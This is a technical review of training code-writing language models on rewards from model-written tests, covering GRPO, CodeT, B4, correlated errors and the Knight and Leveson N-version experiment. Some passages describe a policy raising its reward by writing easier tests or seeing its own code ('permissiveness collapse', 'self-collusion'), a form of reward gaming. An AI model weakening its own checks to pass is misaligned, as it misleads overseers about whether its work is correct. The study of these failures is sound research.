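# Anchoring Model-Written Tests with Independent Evidence

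## Model-written tests as rewards, and what counts as independent evidence

Reinforcement learning from test results trains language models to write programs. The model gets a programming problem in plain English and writes several attempts at it. Software runs each attempt on a set of tests inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where faulty code can do no harm) and converts the results into a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

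The method depends on its tests, and language models now write many of them. Sometimes the policy writes its own. If it misunderstands a problem, it can write a wrong program and a test that the program passes, and still receive a high reward.

One small task shows most of what can go wrong: writing a function that takes a list of numbers and a limit n, and returns how many of the values are at most n. For the list [3, 5, 5, 8] and n = 5, the right answer is 3, but reading "at most 5" as "below 5" gives 1. The two readings differ only when n is in the list. With n = 6, both give 3. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained this misreading into a model to see which kinds of feedback would remove it.

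### How a test result becomes a reward

A test for this task consists of an input (a list and a limit) and the output a program must return to pass. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version of the reward in about 25 lines of Python. The code saves the candidate program and the test file in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second timeout, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Other systems use the pass rate as the reward, so a program that passes four out of five tests earns 0.8.

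A reward of 1 means little on an easy problem, where every attempt earns it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, corrects for this by comparing attempts at the same problem with each other. The policy writes a group of programs, and each program's reward r becomes an advantage A:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

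The update makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the counting task, two of them correct and six with the misreading, and a single test on the list [3, 5, 5, 8] grades them all. The formula gives these advantages:

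| Test | The 2 correct programs | The 6 misread programs |
|---|---|---|
| n = 5, expected output 3 | pass, +1.73 | fail, −0.58 |
| n = 5, expected output 1 | fail, −1.73 | pass, +0.58 |
| n = 6, expected output 3 | pass, 0 | pass, 0 |

When the expected output is wrong, training pushes each of the two correct programs down three times as hard as it pushes each misread program up. With n = 6, all eight rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the group also held a few programs that crash, the misread programs would share a positive advantage with the correct ones. The formula does not distinguish deserved passes from undeserved ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude more generally in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that GRPO amplifies false passes along with true ones.

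### Why models write the tests, and how the tests fail

Good tests take skilled labour. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) still rates curation by human experts as the most accurate way to get them, and several standard coding benchmarks use it. But there are too few expert-curated tests to train on. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Code-A1* that even careful collections typically hold three to five tests per problem. That is too few to tell a correct program from one that handles only the common inputs. But a model can write more tests for any problem on demand.

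A model-written test fails as a reward when its expected output is wrong or when it is too weak to reject a wrong program. The CURE paper, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), illustrates both failures with three model-written tests for one problem. One has a wrong expected output, another is correct but so simple that incomplete code passes it, and the last is correct and demanding.

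Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. The Code-A1 team tested three small coding models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, before any further training and found that 18% to 28% of their individual tests were accurate. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of all generated tests fail when run, and that wrong expected outputs may be the main reason among those that compile. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports a much lower rate, with 623 of 14,320 generated outputs (about 4%) failing because of a wrong expected output. Another 1,073 were placeholders from a single tool, with an assertion that checks nothing. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a since superseded model, write extra tests for real software repairs. Of the 105 tests that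 gave a clear result, 65 failed on the known correct repair. Some had broken imports, and one asserted that a function for encoding text should decode it. These studies differ in their models, in the code under test and in what they count as a failure, so they don't establish a single error rate. A review of 178 publications, *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), lists assertions among the persistent problems and recommends checking expected outputs against specifications or with developers.

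Tests can pass a wrong program (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how false positives reinforce wrong behaviour during training and false negatives penalise right behaviour. A weak test produces only false positives. A wrong expected output produces false negatives, and it also produces false positives whenever a program contains the matching mistake, as in the middle row of the table.

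In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how false passes and false failures combine under GRPO. Let J be the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. The average advantage of correct programs exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, errors mostly slow learning. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it unlearns. The researchers tested this by adding artificial noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning Python tasks, and accuracy went from rising to falling as J crossed zero.

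In the middle row of the table, every correct program fails and every wrong one passes, so J is −1. The calculation applies to each problem separately, so a test writer can be right on most problems and still train the policy toward wrong programs on every problem that contains the words "at most".

### Why training makes it worse

The simplest use of model-written tests involves no training. A model writes many programs, runs them on many tests, and submits the program that does best. A bad test leads, at worst, to one bad choice, and the method works reasonably well even with imperfect tests. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that its model solved 48.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, with one attempt and one test per task, and 60.4% with forty of each. Choosing among the attempts with the benchmark's own tests would have done better still.

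During training, the same bad test grades the policy repeatedly, and each round shifts the policy towards whatever passed in the last. By the thousandth step, the programs being tested differ from those used to measure the tests' accuracy. The Qwen Team argue that tests are only a stand-in for what the user wants, and that optimisation widens the gap between the two.

The harm from wrong rewards depends on the kind of error, perhaps more than on the error rate. Gupta and Joshi contrast random errors, which occur regardless of an answer's content, with systematic errors, which follow from some feature of the answer. In one of their mathematics experiments, a model's accuracy rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards were inverted on 40% of the questions; clean rewards gave 75.85%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell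 to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Random errors give a policy no pattern to exploit, but it can learn to produce a feature that is wrongly rewarded, such as a particular word, or code that counts values below n if the tests reward that.

Weak tests do not always do serious damage, though. In one study in the survey, loose tests from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, accepted wrong programs throughout training, but the problem did not grow over 800 steps. For it to grow, the policy has to find the loophole by chance often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

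The risk is greatest when one model writes both the programs and the tests, because the model can then raise its reward by writing easier tests instead of better programs. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls this permissiveness collapse. If a test is rewarded for letting programs pass, the test with the highest reward is one that every program passes. In the Code-A1 study, Wang and colleagues use the term self-collusion for a version in which the model sees its own code while it writes the tests.

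The reward can also rise for wrong programs without any change in the tests' difficulty. If the model misreads "at most n" as "below n" both when it writes the program and when it writes the test, the wrong program passes and the reward goes up. Such shared mistakes, called correlated errors, can also mislead a system that does no training. *CoSPlay* (2026), in which a model alternately revises its programs and its tests without training, rewrites tests that only a few programs pass, because the test and those programs may share the same faulty logic.

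Some designs that sound fully self-taught avoid the worst of this by rewarding the model's programs based on ground-truth tests, meaning the tests that a study treats as its definition of correctness. In CURE, and in the method of Nunez and Najafirad, one model writes both programs and tests, but its own tests do not grade its programs during training. The model is rewarded for its tests according to how well their verdicts match the ground truth.

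### Who controls each part of a test

Every test has an input, an expected output, and a specification that states what the program should do. It helps to ask who controls each part.

If the policy chooses the inputs, it may never put n in the list, and the misreading goes unnoticed. If it supplies the expected output, it may write 1 where 3 belongs. Running code to compute the output doesn't help if the model wrote the code. In one round of the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, the model with the planted misreading wrote the programs, and they returned the misread count on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. The specification usually comes with the dataset, but in some self-play systems the model invents the problems and writes the specification too. When Chauhan and colleagues asked for lists that did not contain the limit, their models often altered the specification instead,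 with phrases such as "the cap itself does not count". Under that specification, 1 is the right answer for the list above, and an independent check would confirm it.

An anchor is a source of evidence about correctness that the policy's training cannot change. The candidates fix different parts of the test.

Agreement runs many sampled programs on the same input and treats the most common answer as the expected output. It fails if most of the programs count below n, and it is an anchor only while the model that supplies the samples stays fixed. A reference solution is a program that people accepted as correct before training began. It computes the expected output for any input the model proposes, and would return 3 here. Properties are conditions that every correct output must meet, and checking them does not require knowing the exact answer. For example, the count never exceeds the length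 of the list, though the misread program satisfies this property too. A metamorphic relation is a similar rule that states how the output must change when the input does. If another copy of n is added to the list, the count must rise by one. The misread program fails that check, but somebody has to think of the rule, and a model with the misreading probably would not. Human-written tests fix both the input and the expected output, and catch this mistake only if one of them has n in the list. The tests can also come from a different model, such as a frozen copy of the policy, a separately trained test writer or a model from another developer's family. Training the policy does not change that model's mistakes, but they may still be the same as the policy's.

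### What different experiments can show

Studies of these anchors differ widely in design, and a good result in one kind of study does not imply a good result in another. Selection experiments do not train the model. Researchers collect finished programs, use the tests to choose one, and count how often the choice is right. This measures how well the tests distinguish programs in a fixed pool, but it does not show what happens when the programs start adapting to the tests.

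Only training experiments show that. They cost more and are narrower in scope. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, so it is unclear how well their results generalize. A failed training run also rarely reveals which mistake the reward let through. Planted-error experiments, such as the one by Chauhan and colleagues, avoid this problem by first putting a known mistake into the model and then tracking it, but that mistake is artificial and the model makes it on nearly every attempt.

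Audits check the tests and reference solutions for errors. They matter because an anchor can be wrong even if it is independent of the policy, and human-written test suites contain errors. An audit can count those errors without showing whether a policy would exploit them.

Researchers need held-out tests, which are ground-truth tests kept out of the reward, to tell whether the policy has improved. Gupta and Joshi report, for example, that the loose MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests changed by 0.20.

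## Theory: when agreement between programs and tests shows correctness

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and nobody knows the right outputs. Four of the programs behave identically, and the other six all behave differently. The four seem more likely to be correct, since programs can be wrong in many ways but correct programs must all give the same answers. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a selection rule called dual execution agreement. One model writes both the programs and the tests, and software runs every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and the group's score is its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The rule selects a program from the highest-scoring group, and it improved accuracy on all four benchmarks tested.

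### Why agreement counts as evidence

CodeT relies on the assumptions that the model samples its programs and tests independently and at random, and that wrong programs vary so much that two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. The idea comes from RANSAC, a method for fitting a curve to noisy data in which the good points lie along the curve while the bad ones are scattered.

A little probability shows why a large group is then likely to be correct. Let p be the chance that a sampled program is correct, and q the chance that it has one particular wrong behaviour. Two groups have a and b programs, one of them is the correct group, and before counting either could be. If the group of a is correct, the chance of this split is proportional to p^a × q^b. If the group of b is correct, it is proportional to q^a × p^b. Dividing gives the odds that the group of a is the correct one:

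odds = (p / q)^(a − b)

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are split evenly among 14 kinds, so that p = 0.3 and q = 0.05. The odds that a group of five programs is the correct one, rather than a group of two, are then 6³, or 216 to 1. Correct programs can be a minority as long as they are more common than any single mistake.

When programs make one particular mistake with probability q, and q is higher than the probability p of being correct, p / q is below 1 and each extra program in the larger group makes that group less likely to be correct. The counts look the same whether p is above or below q, so evidence from outside the samples is needed to tell which is larger.

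Passing tests is also evidence of correctness. A correct program passes every correct test, while a wrong program passes a wrong test only if its output matches the wrong expected output. If programs and tests tend to be wrong in different ways, wrong programs pass the easy tests and few others. A large group of programs that all pass the same large set of tests is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, though this doesn't explain why the number of programs should be multiplied by the number of tests.

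### The Bayesian version

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, worked out what the best possible selection rule would be when the table of passes and failures is the only evidence. They assume that at least one program is correct and that all correct programs pass the same tests. Each program is correct with probability θx and each test with probability θy, independently of everything else. A pass or failure then depends only on whether that program and that test are correct:

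| | Correct test | Wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | always passes | always fails |
| Wrong program | passes with probability θ1 | passes with probability θ0 |

Bayes' theorem turns this into a score for each guess about which programs and tests are correct. A guess's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed table if the guess is true. The four rates are unknown, so B4 gives each a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and averages over it. Each average is a Beta function, and the score is the product of the four, which gives B4 its name. N programs and M tests allow 2^(N+M) guesses, but B4 only scores those that treat one whole group, and the tests it passes, as correct.

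B4 depends heavily on its priors. Chen and colleagues measured the rates for five models on HumanEval, a set of hand-written Python problems, and found θ0 close to zero on most problems while θ1 varied widely. Their explanation is that a wrong program can pass a wrong test only by matching the test's particular flaw. B4 therefore uses a prior for θ0 concentrated near zero, and priors for θx and θy that favour large groups, which CodeT also favours. The error in the resulting posterior has an upper bound that depends on how far these priors are from the true distributions.

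The paper's small example has four programs and five tests for adding two numbers. Two correct programs pass the three correct tests. One wrong program passes four tests, including both wrong ones, and another wrong program passes two. The rule the paper calls MaxPass picks the program that passes the most tests, so it picks the first wrong program. CodeT picks the correct pair, scoring it 6 and the wrong programs 4 and 2. B4 picks the same pair, with a score about ten times the next best.

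The analysis also shows when the simpler rules work. MaxPass approaches perfect accuracy as the number of correct tests grows, but its accuracy falls towards zero as wrong programs accumulate, because one of them eventually passes the most tests by chance. CodeT improves with more programs only if the correct group's share of the samples, times the number of tests it passes, exceeds the same product for a competing wrong group. If the wrong group's product is larger, the chance that CodeT ranks it first approaches 1 as programs are added. There is no matching theorem for B4.

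In Chen and colleagues' experiments on real model output, B4 beat CodeT by 6.1% to 7.5% in relative terms, and by 10.1% to 12.0% on problems where fewer than half the programs were correct. The experiments excluded problems where every program was wrong and no selection rule could succeed.

### Where the assumptions fail

The counting task from the previous section violates these assumptions because some programs and tests misread the same phrase, "at most n". Six of the ten programs count only the values below n. Of the ten model-written tests, four use lists that don't contain n, four expect the count of values below n, and two expect the correct count.

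| Programs | 4 tests without n | 4 misread tests | 2 correct tests | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 misread | pass | pass | fail | 6 × 8 = 48 |
| 4 correct | pass | fail | pass | 4 × 6 = 24 |

The misread programs form the larger group, pass more tests and get twice the CodeT score. Every rule described so far chooses them.

B4 also scores the misread group higher, and by a much wider margin. With the settings from its worked example, the misread group's score is about 1.1 million times the correct group's. If the correct group is right, six wrong programs have passed all four wrong tests, giving 24 passes of a kind the prior treats as rare. If the misread group is right, there are only eight such passes. B4 treats the 24 as separate coincidences, though a single misreading produced all of them. The larger settings in the paper's main experiments would widen the margin further.

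Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in B4. They write that when a model misinterprets a problem, its wrong tests may match what its wrong programs do, and programs with similar errors may pass and fail the same tests. They judge that the prior's benefits outweigh this problem, which seems fair for their benchmarks, where θ0 was mostly low. But a benchmark average is weak evidence about a particular ambiguous phrase. The numbers in the table are invented, but the planted-error experiment by Chauhan and colleagues showed a more extreme version of the same pattern.

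Calculating the probabilities exactly doesn't help here. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai (2026) replaced B4's whole-group shortcut with an exact calculation of each program's chance of being correct. At the default settings, this changed the selected program in none of 2,421 comparisons on older data and none of 4,035 comparisons on 1,345 saved sets of programs and tests from CoSPlay. Across 80 combinations of priors on the CoSPlay data, it changed the selected program in 85 of 107,600 comparisons. Four of those changes improved the expected result and five made it worse.

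The CoSPlay data also fit B4's modeling assumptions poorly. In 774 of the 1,345 sets, no program passed all the available held-out tests. In 156 sets, at least two programs passed all of them but differed on the model-written tests, which B4's model rules out for correct programs. Some of those programs may have been wrong, however, because each set had at most eight held-out tests.

Cai also constructs two situations that produce exactly the same distribution of passes and failures, so no rule can tell them apart from the table alone. Each situation has two tests, and 97% of the programs pass both. In the first, 96% of the programs are correct and so are both tests. In the second, about 1% of the programs are correct, both tests are wrong, and a wrong program passes each test 99% of the time. A rule's success rates in the two situations can't add up to more than 0.99, so a rule that nearly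 always succeeds in one must nearly always fail in the other. B4 can choose between them only by its prior, which by default strongly disfavours the situation with the wrong tests.

### More samples and shared mistakes

Sampling more tests seems like an obvious remedy. It does reduce variance, the luck involved in which tests the model happened to write, but even that benefit runs out quickly if the tests resemble each other. If k tests have equal variance and an average correlation r between pairs, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k times the variance of one test. They are worth as much as this many independent tests:

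effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Sixteen tests count as sixteen independent ones when the correlation r is 0, but as only about 1.9 when r is 0.5. Adding more tests with the same correlation of 0.5 can't raise that count above 2.

Nunez and Najafirad, who use this formula in their training method, argue that tests sampled from one policy correlate because they cluster around the most likely inputs. Their method samples 32 tests and keeps 16, giving lower ranks to invalid tests, repeated inputs and tests with the same pattern of passes and failures. In the counting example, keeping one test per pattern would leave three: one that every program passes, one that only the misread programs pass and one that only the correct programs pass. Each group of programs then passes two tests. The misread tests no longer outnumber the correct ones, but the misread programs still win, 12 to 8.

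Noise also depends on how one measures agreement. Requiring two programs to match on every test treats a near match the same as a complete mismatch. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche et al., 2026) compares this with a softer measure, the share of outputs on which two programs agree. With m test suites, the soft measure's signal-to-noise ratio is at least m² times higher. It better estimates how similar the programs are, but similarity doesn't establish correctness, since six programs with the same misreading are also similar.

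A shared error is a bias, and sampling more programs can make it look more like the correct answer. Suppose each program independently has a 60% chance of containing the same misreading and is otherwise correct. Programs with the misreading will be in the majority about 75% of the time in a sample of 11, and about 98% of the time in a sample of 101.

Even if these samples are drawn independently, they tend to fail on the same problems because the model's chance of error varies from problem to problem. If a model has a 10% chance of failing on each problem, two samples both fail on 1% of problems. If it instead always fails on one problem in ten and never on the others, its average error rate is still 10%, but both samples fail on 10% of problems. In general, the chance that both fail is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the error rate across problems. A second sample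 is therefore least useful on the problems where the first is most likely to be wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recounts that cost kept interest mostly within safety-critical systems until language models made extra versions cheap. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that separately written versions would fail independently.

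*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems, such as handling boundary conditions incorrectly, which is also the kind of mistake in the counting task. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, and each got a different set because a shared set would have filtered out common faults.

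Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a separate, heavily tested "gold" program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 127 inputs with multiple failures would be expected. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

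Some of the shared faults were mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited numerical precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. That fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

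The result drew years of criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students. In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, the critics call the programming process casual, the acceptance tests too few and the problem too small. They also cite a UCLA study of six versions, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair of them was identical.

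Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had not tested for independence. Voting fails when versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and in their own experiment seemingly unrelated faults had often caused such shared failures. UCLA's 64-page specification had also fixed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ. On program quality, Knight and Leveson's versions had lower failure rates than any the UCLA group had published. Their best evidence is a replication by Eckhardt and colleagues, including John Kelly, one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* used 20 versions from four universities and, by Knight and Leveson's account, also found that failures were not independent.

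Voting still removed most failures. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a majority of three, but under independence the three-version rate would have been about 0.000001. This difference matters most for claims of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence for such claims.

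The experiment tested student-written versions of only one program, and they failed far less often than most model-written code. Even so, it probably understates the problem for samples from one language model, because the students had different educations and worked at two universities, while a model's samples all come from the same training. Knight and Leveson also suspected that people who write test data make the same mistakes as people who write programs, and cited a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They had no direct proof, but if they are right, having humans write the tests reduces shared errors without removing them.

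### Errors that are independent given the truth

Machine learning has a precise version of the condition that programs and tests need to meet. In co-training, two classifiers look at different parts of the same example and supply labels for each other. One might read the words on a web page while the other reads the links that point to it. The standard analysis assumes that the two views are independent given the true label. (Nunez and Najafirad use the same word for training one model in two roles, which does not guarantee this.)

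Programs and tests are independent given the truth if knowing that one is wrong doesn't help you predict whether the other is wrong too. They should still agree when written for the same problem, because both should reflect the same right answer.

If two yes-or-no judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time and both are right 64% of the time. They therefore agree 68% of the time, and about 6% of those agreements are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 14%. If they always err together, 20% of agreements are wrong, so the second judge adds nothing.

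Independence isn't enough, because each view must also be right more often than wrong. In the counting example, the expected outputs of the six tests with n in the list match the programs' outputs in 6 × 4 = 24 misread pairs and 4 × 2 = 8 correct pairs, so 75% of the matching pairs are wrong. That would hold even if the model had drawn every program and test separately, because both views are usually wrong on this problem, for the same reason.

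### Which assumption each anchor tries to restore

Agreement among many programs does not restore independence or accuracy. It is evidence of correctness only if wrong programs tend to fail in different ways, and sampling all the programs from the same model does not make them do so.

With a reference solution, programs and tests don't need to err independently, because the reference solution computes the expected outputs. With all ten tests corrected, the four correct programs score 4 × 10 = 40 and the six based on the misreading score 6 × 4 = 24. But if none of the lists contained n, all ten programs would fall into one group, and a random pick from it would be wrong 60% of the time.

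Properties and metamorphic relations are meant to provide a second reading of the specification, with different errors. This works only if the model doesn't repeat its misreading when it writes the property or relation. A model that takes "at most n" to mean "below n" could also write a relation in which adding a copy of n to the list doesn't change the result.

Human-written tests are meant to provide the same independence, but how a system uses them matters as much as who wrote them. If every program must pass the human tests, one correct test with n in the list eliminates all six programs based on the misreading. If the system instead adds the human tests to the model's ten and uses CodeT's scoring, six human tests only bring the correct group to a tie at 48, and it needs a seventh to win.

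Using a test writer that is frozen, separately trained or from a different model family is meant to break the link between the program's errors and the test's. A frozen copy of the policy starts with the same misreading, so a writer from another family has a better chance of reading the phrase correctly, but it would still have to be right often. If four of the six tests that contain n are correct, the misread programs win by 36 to 32. The correct programs win only if five are correct, by 36 to 30.

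## Selection experiments: choosing programs by agreement, without training

Selection experiments test whether choosing programs by agreement works on real model output, without training the model. CodeT set the pattern in 2022, and the four 2026 studies discussed below reuse its scoring or compare against it.

### The CodeT procedure

CodeT first samples programs from a model, then asks the same model for tests. The prompt for the tests contains the problem description, an empty function body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word "assert", which the model continues with an input and an expected output. CodeT then applies the rule in the previous section. It runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It returns one program from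 the group with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced CodeT, illustrate its scoring with a function that should return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three of five tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT returns one of the first two programs, whereas a rule that only counted passed tests would choose the third.

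The paper's experiments use a slightly different score, which multiplies the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs. Chen and colleagues consider passing more tests to be stronger evidence than agreeing with more programs, and the square root worked at least as well as the plain product. The pair in the squaring example still scores higher, by about 4.2 to 4. In the counting task from the previous section, the six programs based on the misreading also still score higher, but by about 19.6 to 12 instead of 48 to 24.

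### The 2022 results

Chen and colleagues deleted the worked examples from the problem descriptions so the model could not copy them into its tests. Their strongest results came from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that period. The table gives its pass@1, the percentage of problems it solved with a single submitted program.

| Benchmark | Programs sampled per problem | Without CodeT | With CodeT |
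|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100 | 47.0 | 65.8 |
| MBPP | 100 | 58.1 | 67.7 |
| APPS, introductory | 50 | 27.2 | 34.6 |
| APPS, competition | 50 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

APPS and CodeContests are collections of problems from programming websites, and CodeContests consists entirely of competition problems.

An older way to use agreement needs no expected outputs. AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming competitions, ran its programs on generated inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted programs from the largest groups. In Chen and colleagues' version of this method, code-davinci-002 scored 55.1 on HumanEval. This score may understate the original method's performance, since they had no access to AlphaCode's input generator and used the inputs from CodeT's tests instead.

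Clustering by output can favour programs that return zero or an empty string for every input, because they all agree with each other and can form the largest group. Tests with expected outputs penalise such programs, which usually fail them. When Chen and colleagues kept CodeT's groups but ranked them only by their number of programs, the score was 55.9, close to that of AlphaCode-style clustering. Ranking them only by passed tests gave 58.4, and using both, as CodeT does, gave 65.8.

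In one HumanEval problem, the two counts favored different groups of programs. The problem asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold, and a smaller model, code-cushman-001, often got the boundary wrong. It wrote 61 programs that handled the boundary correctly and passed 218 tests, and 30 that accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226. CodeT still chose the correct group because it was twice as large. The mistake is nearly the same as reading "at most n" as "below n", but here most of the programs were correct.

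### Why the gain depends on the tests

*CoSPlay* includes a calculation that shows how good the tests need to be. In the notation of the previous section, θy is the share of tests that are correct, θ1 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and θ0 is the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes a random test with probability θy. A wrong program passes with probability θ1θy + θ0(1 − θy). Correct programs therefore pass more tests on average only if

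θy > θ0 / (1 − θ1 + θ0)

If wrong programs pass 40% of correct tests and 5% of wrong ones, the threshold is about 8%. Even a test suite that is mostly wrong can then favour correct programs, as long as the wrong programs don't share its mistakes. In the counting task, the misread programs share the suite's mistakes. They pass four of the six correct tests and all four wrong ones, so the threshold is 75%, but only 60% of the tests are correct.

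Chen and colleagues measured something close to θ0. They called a test toxic if the reference solution fails it but at least one sampled program passes it. Models with fewer toxic tests gained more from CodeT. The researchers also used tests written by code-davinci-002 to choose among weaker models' programs, to separate the effect of the tests from that of the programs. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, improved from 36.7 to 47.7 on HumanEval. InCoder, with 6.7 billion, improved from 34.4 to 50.3 on MBPP. The programs came from the same models as before, so these models had already written many correct programs that the weaker tests had failed to select.

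Better tests helped more than additional tests. With only ten tests per problem instead of several hundred, code-davinci-002 still scored 56.5 on HumanEval and kept about half of its full gain. Code coverage, a common measure of test quality, was a poor predictor of how much tests helped, since a test can run every line of a program and still specify the wrong output. InCoder's tests ran 94% of the lines in the reference solutions, almost as many as code-davinci-002's, yet CodeT improved InCoder's HumanEval score by only 4.2 points.

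On competition problems, both the programs and the tests were weak. Even with 1,000 samples, code-davinci-002 produced a correct program for only 13.9% of CodeContests problems, which limits what any selection rule could achieve. Trivial programs that returned a constant or repeated their input made up about 92 of every 1,000 samples. Removing them raised CodeT's result only from 2.1 to 2.7, so they weren't the main problem.

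In another experiment, Chen and colleagues put one worked example back into each description and rejected programs that failed it. The example came with the problem, so its expected output did not depend on the model.

| Selection rule, code-davinci-002 | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| CodeT | 47.3 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Reject programs that fail the example | 43.6 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
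| Reject those programs, then apply CodeT | 49.6 | 7.9 | 9.6 |

On CodeContests, this simple filter did far better than CodeT with up to 250 model-written tests, and applying CodeT afterwards made the result slightly worse. The researchers inspected the failures and blamed low-quality tests. This may be the paper's most useful comparison for anyone deciding where to get evidence on hard problems, because a small amount of trusted evidence helped more than a lot of agreement.

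Even on HumanEval, CodeT ranked a wrong group of programs first for 53 of the 164 problems, although code-cushman-001 had written a correct program for each of the 53. Chen and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these cases to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem. On a problem about finding the smallest sum of a run of consecutive numbers, CodeT ranked 16 wrong programs that passed 102 tests above seven correct ones that passed 96. Those wrong programs and the tests favoring them were based on the same misreading of the task.

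### Using programs to filter the tests

CodeT uses tests to choose a program, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) also uses the chosen program to filter the tests. In its method, ConVerTest, the model first writes a test without an expected output. The model then completes the test several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most common completion. Separately, the model drafts programs, generates questions about possible flaws in them, answers the questions and revises the drafts. CodeT's scoring selects one of the revised programs, and ConVerTest discards every test that this program fails.

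The researchers tried this with Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5-Mini and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on two sets of Python problems: BigCodeBench-Hard, which relies heavily on software libraries, and LBPP, which has 161 handwritten problems. They counted a test as valid if the reference solution passed it. The filter raised the share of valid tests in all six combinations of model and problem set, from 51% to 90% for Gemma on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 77% to 84% for GPT-5-Mini on LBPP. It kept at least 89% of the valid tests, and line coverage fell by no more than two points.

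Most of the improvement seems to come from the agreement step. With Gemma on LBPP, 38% of tests were valid when the model wrote each one in a single step. Filtering those tests with unrevised programs raised this to 76%, and the full method reached 84%.

ConVerTest tries to keep programs and tests from sharing mistakes by producing them in different ways. This should work well for accidental errors. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, 19 called a library function incorrectly, and a program would have to make a matching mistake to pass. But 39 came from misunderstood logic, misread edge cases or ambiguous descriptions, and a program from the same model could easily contain the same misunderstanding.

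If it does, the filter can make the tests worse. In the counting task, CodeT's scoring would select a misread program. The filter would then keep the four tests whose lists don't contain n and the four tests that share the misreading, and discard the two correct tests that could have exposed the mistake. The share of valid tests would fall from 60% to 50%, and the misread program would pass every remaining test. Taherkhani and colleagues list wrong but consistent outputs among their method's limitations, but their averages suggest that this isn't usual on these benchmarks.

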